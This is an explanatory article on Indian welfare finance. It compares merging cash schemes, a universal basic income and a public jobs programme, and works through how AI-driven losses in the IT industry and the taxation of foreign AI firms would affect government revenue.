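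Merging the schemes would leave some families with less. If the government shared the 4.6 trillion rupees equally among 1.4 billion people, each would get about 274 rupees a month. A family of five in Tamil Nadu that receives all three kinds of help now gets 500 rupees a month from PM-KISAN, 1,000 from the payment to the mother, and grain that costs the state about 1,180, for a total of about 2,680. After the merger it would get about 1,370. The difference would go to people who now receive less, including the rich. Protecting such families under a merged scheme would require a good deal of new money.

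No large party had taken up UBI by July, according to Khar. Congress had not revived its pledge, and the governing alliance under the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had long opposed the idea. Modi used to mock handouts as "revdi", a sweet that people give away at festivals. Both nevertheless pay cash to women in the states they govern, so their objection to unearned money is limited.

Government economists are mostly cautious. Their strongest objection, in the Economic Survey for 2025–26, is that the payments leave less money for other spending. Salaries, pensions, interest and subsidies already took about 62% of the states' revenue in 2023–24, and about half of the states that make the payments expect to borrow for everyday costs. They would rather copy Mexico and Brazil, where poor families got money on condition that their children went to school and had health checks. Business Today's *CEA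 Nageswaran backs freebies, but with a catch* (2026) reports that the present chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, also favours conditions. According to Webindia123's *Question is affordability, whether other expenditure can benefit people more than freebies* (2026), he accepts that a democratic government is obliged to provide welfare but asks whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

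That is the right test, but critics sometimes overstate the evidence when they apply it. Bhattacharjee writes that unconditional transfers account for 1.25% of state economies and 8.26% of state budgets, but those are the highest figures in Singh's ranges, which start at 0.19% and 0.68%. The Survey also cites evidence that such payments can reduce women's participation in paid work. But its doubts about nutrition and schooling rely on an analysis of 72 cash programmes, which found that recipients worked more on average.

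Shamika Ravi, a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, considers some freebies wasteful and others "hugely beneficial", according to Business Today's *Why freebies may be helping, not hurting, India's growth* (2026). Freebies are also debated in Vembu's home state, where experts told Emmanuel (2026), in *Tamil Nadu's freebie debate*, that people should judge such payments against the country's inequalities. But someone can support free grain for the poor without supporting a basic income that also pays the middle class.

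### A payment for everyone or jobs for some

Vembu would rather create jobs than hand out money, and a rough calculation can compare the two. Suppose India either paid 2,000 rupees a month to each of a billion adults, or employed 100 million people at 15,000 rupees a month to restore land and care for others. Nobody has proposed either scheme in this form, and the round numbers are only illustrative.

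| | UBI | Public jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Monthly payment | 2,000 rupees | 15,000 rupees |
| Yearly cost | 24 trillion rupees | 18 trillion rupees, wages only |
| Share of GDP | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Share of all central taxes | 54% | 41% |
| Share of what the centre keeps | 84% | 63% |

The last two rows use the 2026–27 budget. Lokmat Times (2026) gives 44.04 trillion rupees for the central government's total tax collection, and *Union Budget 2026* (Surabhi, 2026) gives 28.66 trillion for the amount left after the states' share. GDP is the 2025–26 figure. It grew by 11.4%, before adjusting for inflation, in the first half of the current financial year. If growth continues at that rate, the shares of GDP would fall to about 6.2% and 4.7%.

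The jobs look cheaper only because the table leaves out spades, saplings, transport and supervisors. If wages made up three-quarters of the total, the jobs would also cost 24 trillion. The old rural employment guarantee allowed up to 40% of spending to go on materials, and at that share the jobs would cost 30 trillion. A carer needs much less equipment than a team building a dam, so the total depends heavily on which of Vembu's activities the state pays for.

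The UBI and the public jobs scheme would cost roughly the same, but each worker would get seven and a half times as much as a UBI recipient, and the other 900 million adults would get nothing directly. A couple would receive 4,000 rupees a month from the UBI, compared with 15,000 from the jobs scheme if one of them had a public job and nothing if neither did.

A UBI of 2,000 rupees would be a large sum for a poor villager. The government's household survey for 2023–24 found that rural Indians spent about 4,100 rupees each per month on average. The UBI would do little for a programmer with a home loan, and 15,000 rupees for planting trees might not help him much more. Both schemes would pay far less than Musk's universal high income, which Sanjeev Sanyal said would bankrupt governments.

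The state would also struggle to stop at 100 million jobs. For 25 days' work a month, the jobs would pay 600 rupees a day, nearly twice the average in the rural job scheme. Farmhands, security guards and shop assistants would apply along with the unemployed. The government has a long record of turning people away, and it would have to do so again unless it expanded the programme or lowered the wage.

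Paying for the UBI would be hard too. Even if the government scrapped the free grain, the farm payments and the states' payments to women, it would need another 19.4 trillion rupees, which means raising central taxes by 44%. A rich country could recover much of a UBI from better-off recipients through income tax, but India could recover less because few Indians pay income tax.

### What happens to the money if AI hits the IT industry

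Both schemes need revenue just when AI might be reducing it. There was no sign of a collapse by the autumn of 2026. According to Times of Oman's *India's GDP grows 7.9% in Q2 FY27, nominal GDP expands 12.5%* (2026), Indian exports in July to September were 15.3% higher than a year earlier after inflation, and output in the group of industries that includes finance, property and IT grew by 11.8%. But an industry can stop hiring and still grow if its existing staff produce more.

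The direct loss of income tax from IT jobs would be smaller than one might expect. Under the standard rules, people with a taxable income of up to 1.2 million rupees a year pay no income tax, and that includes most beginners. A senior engineer with a taxable income of 2.4 million pays about 300,000. If a million engineers at that level lost their jobs and found no other work, the government would lose 0.3 trillion rupees, or 0.7% of central taxes. Paying each of them 25,000 rupees a month while they looked for work would cost another 0.3 trillion a year. India could afford that, and it would cost far less than a UBI or 100 million public jobs.

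A wider slump would be much more serious. Engineers employ drivers and cooks, buy flats and eat in restaurants, and their employers pay tax on profits. If lower spending and profits reduced central taxes by 5%, the government would lose 2.2 trillion rupees, nearly the whole budget for free grain. More people would also want public jobs, and twenty million extra workers would add 3.6 trillion rupees in wages. A UBI would cost the same in good years and bad, so the government could at least predict the cost.

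The *Economic Survey 2025-26* credits services exports and foreign-exchange reserves with keeping India's external accounts manageable. If foreign clients bought less from Indian IT firms, the rupee would probably fall, and imported oil and computer chips would cost more. Both the 2,000 rupees and the 15,000 would buy less.

### Taxing AI profits earned abroad

The obvious way to fund a basic income is to tax those who gain from AI. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, describes a proposed "automation dividend", a tax on part of AI's productivity gains that would pay for an income floor. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a UBI could draw on "taxes on relevant companies". But most of these companies are American, and if the US government taxed them, it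 would presumably spend the money on Americans.

Whether India gets a share of the gains from AI depends on who buys it. Suppose an American bank pays an Indian IT firm 100 rupees, and the firm spends 60 of them on staff in Bengaluru. If the firm replaced the staff with an American AI model that costs 30, its profit would rise by 30, which India could tax, and the other 30 would go to America. If the bank instead dropped the Indian firm and bought the model itself, all 100 rupees would go from one American company to another, and India would have no seller, customer or machine on its territory to tax.

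India has only a little more power to tax foreign firms when the customer is Indian. Under most tax treaties, it can tax a foreign firm's business profits only if the firm has a fixed place of business in the country. It does charge a sales tax, normally 18%, on digital services from abroad. Companies that buy these services can usually claim the tax back, so consumers bear most of the burden.

A levy on the whole payment can be collected without working out where the profit was made. India used to charge 6% on what its businesses paid foreign firms for online advertising and 2% on some other online sales. The United States objected, and India had dropped both levies by April 2025. Even if the United States accepted a new 6% levy and Indians spent a trillion rupees a year on foreign AI, it would raise only 60 billion rupees, enough to fund the illustrative UBI for about 22 hours.

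For now, the government is more interested in attracting these companies. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Budget Highlights*, the 2026–27 budget gave foreign firms a tax holiday until 2047 on global cloud services run from Indian data centres. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit remains taxable. The holiday may bring in construction work and computing capacity, but India has given up tax on some of the profits from machines in the country.

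This strengthens Vembu's case for Indian deep tech. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts think India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI. An Indian company that did so would owe tax in India on its sales to that American bank, and the government could spend the revenue on either a UBI or paying pond-diggers.
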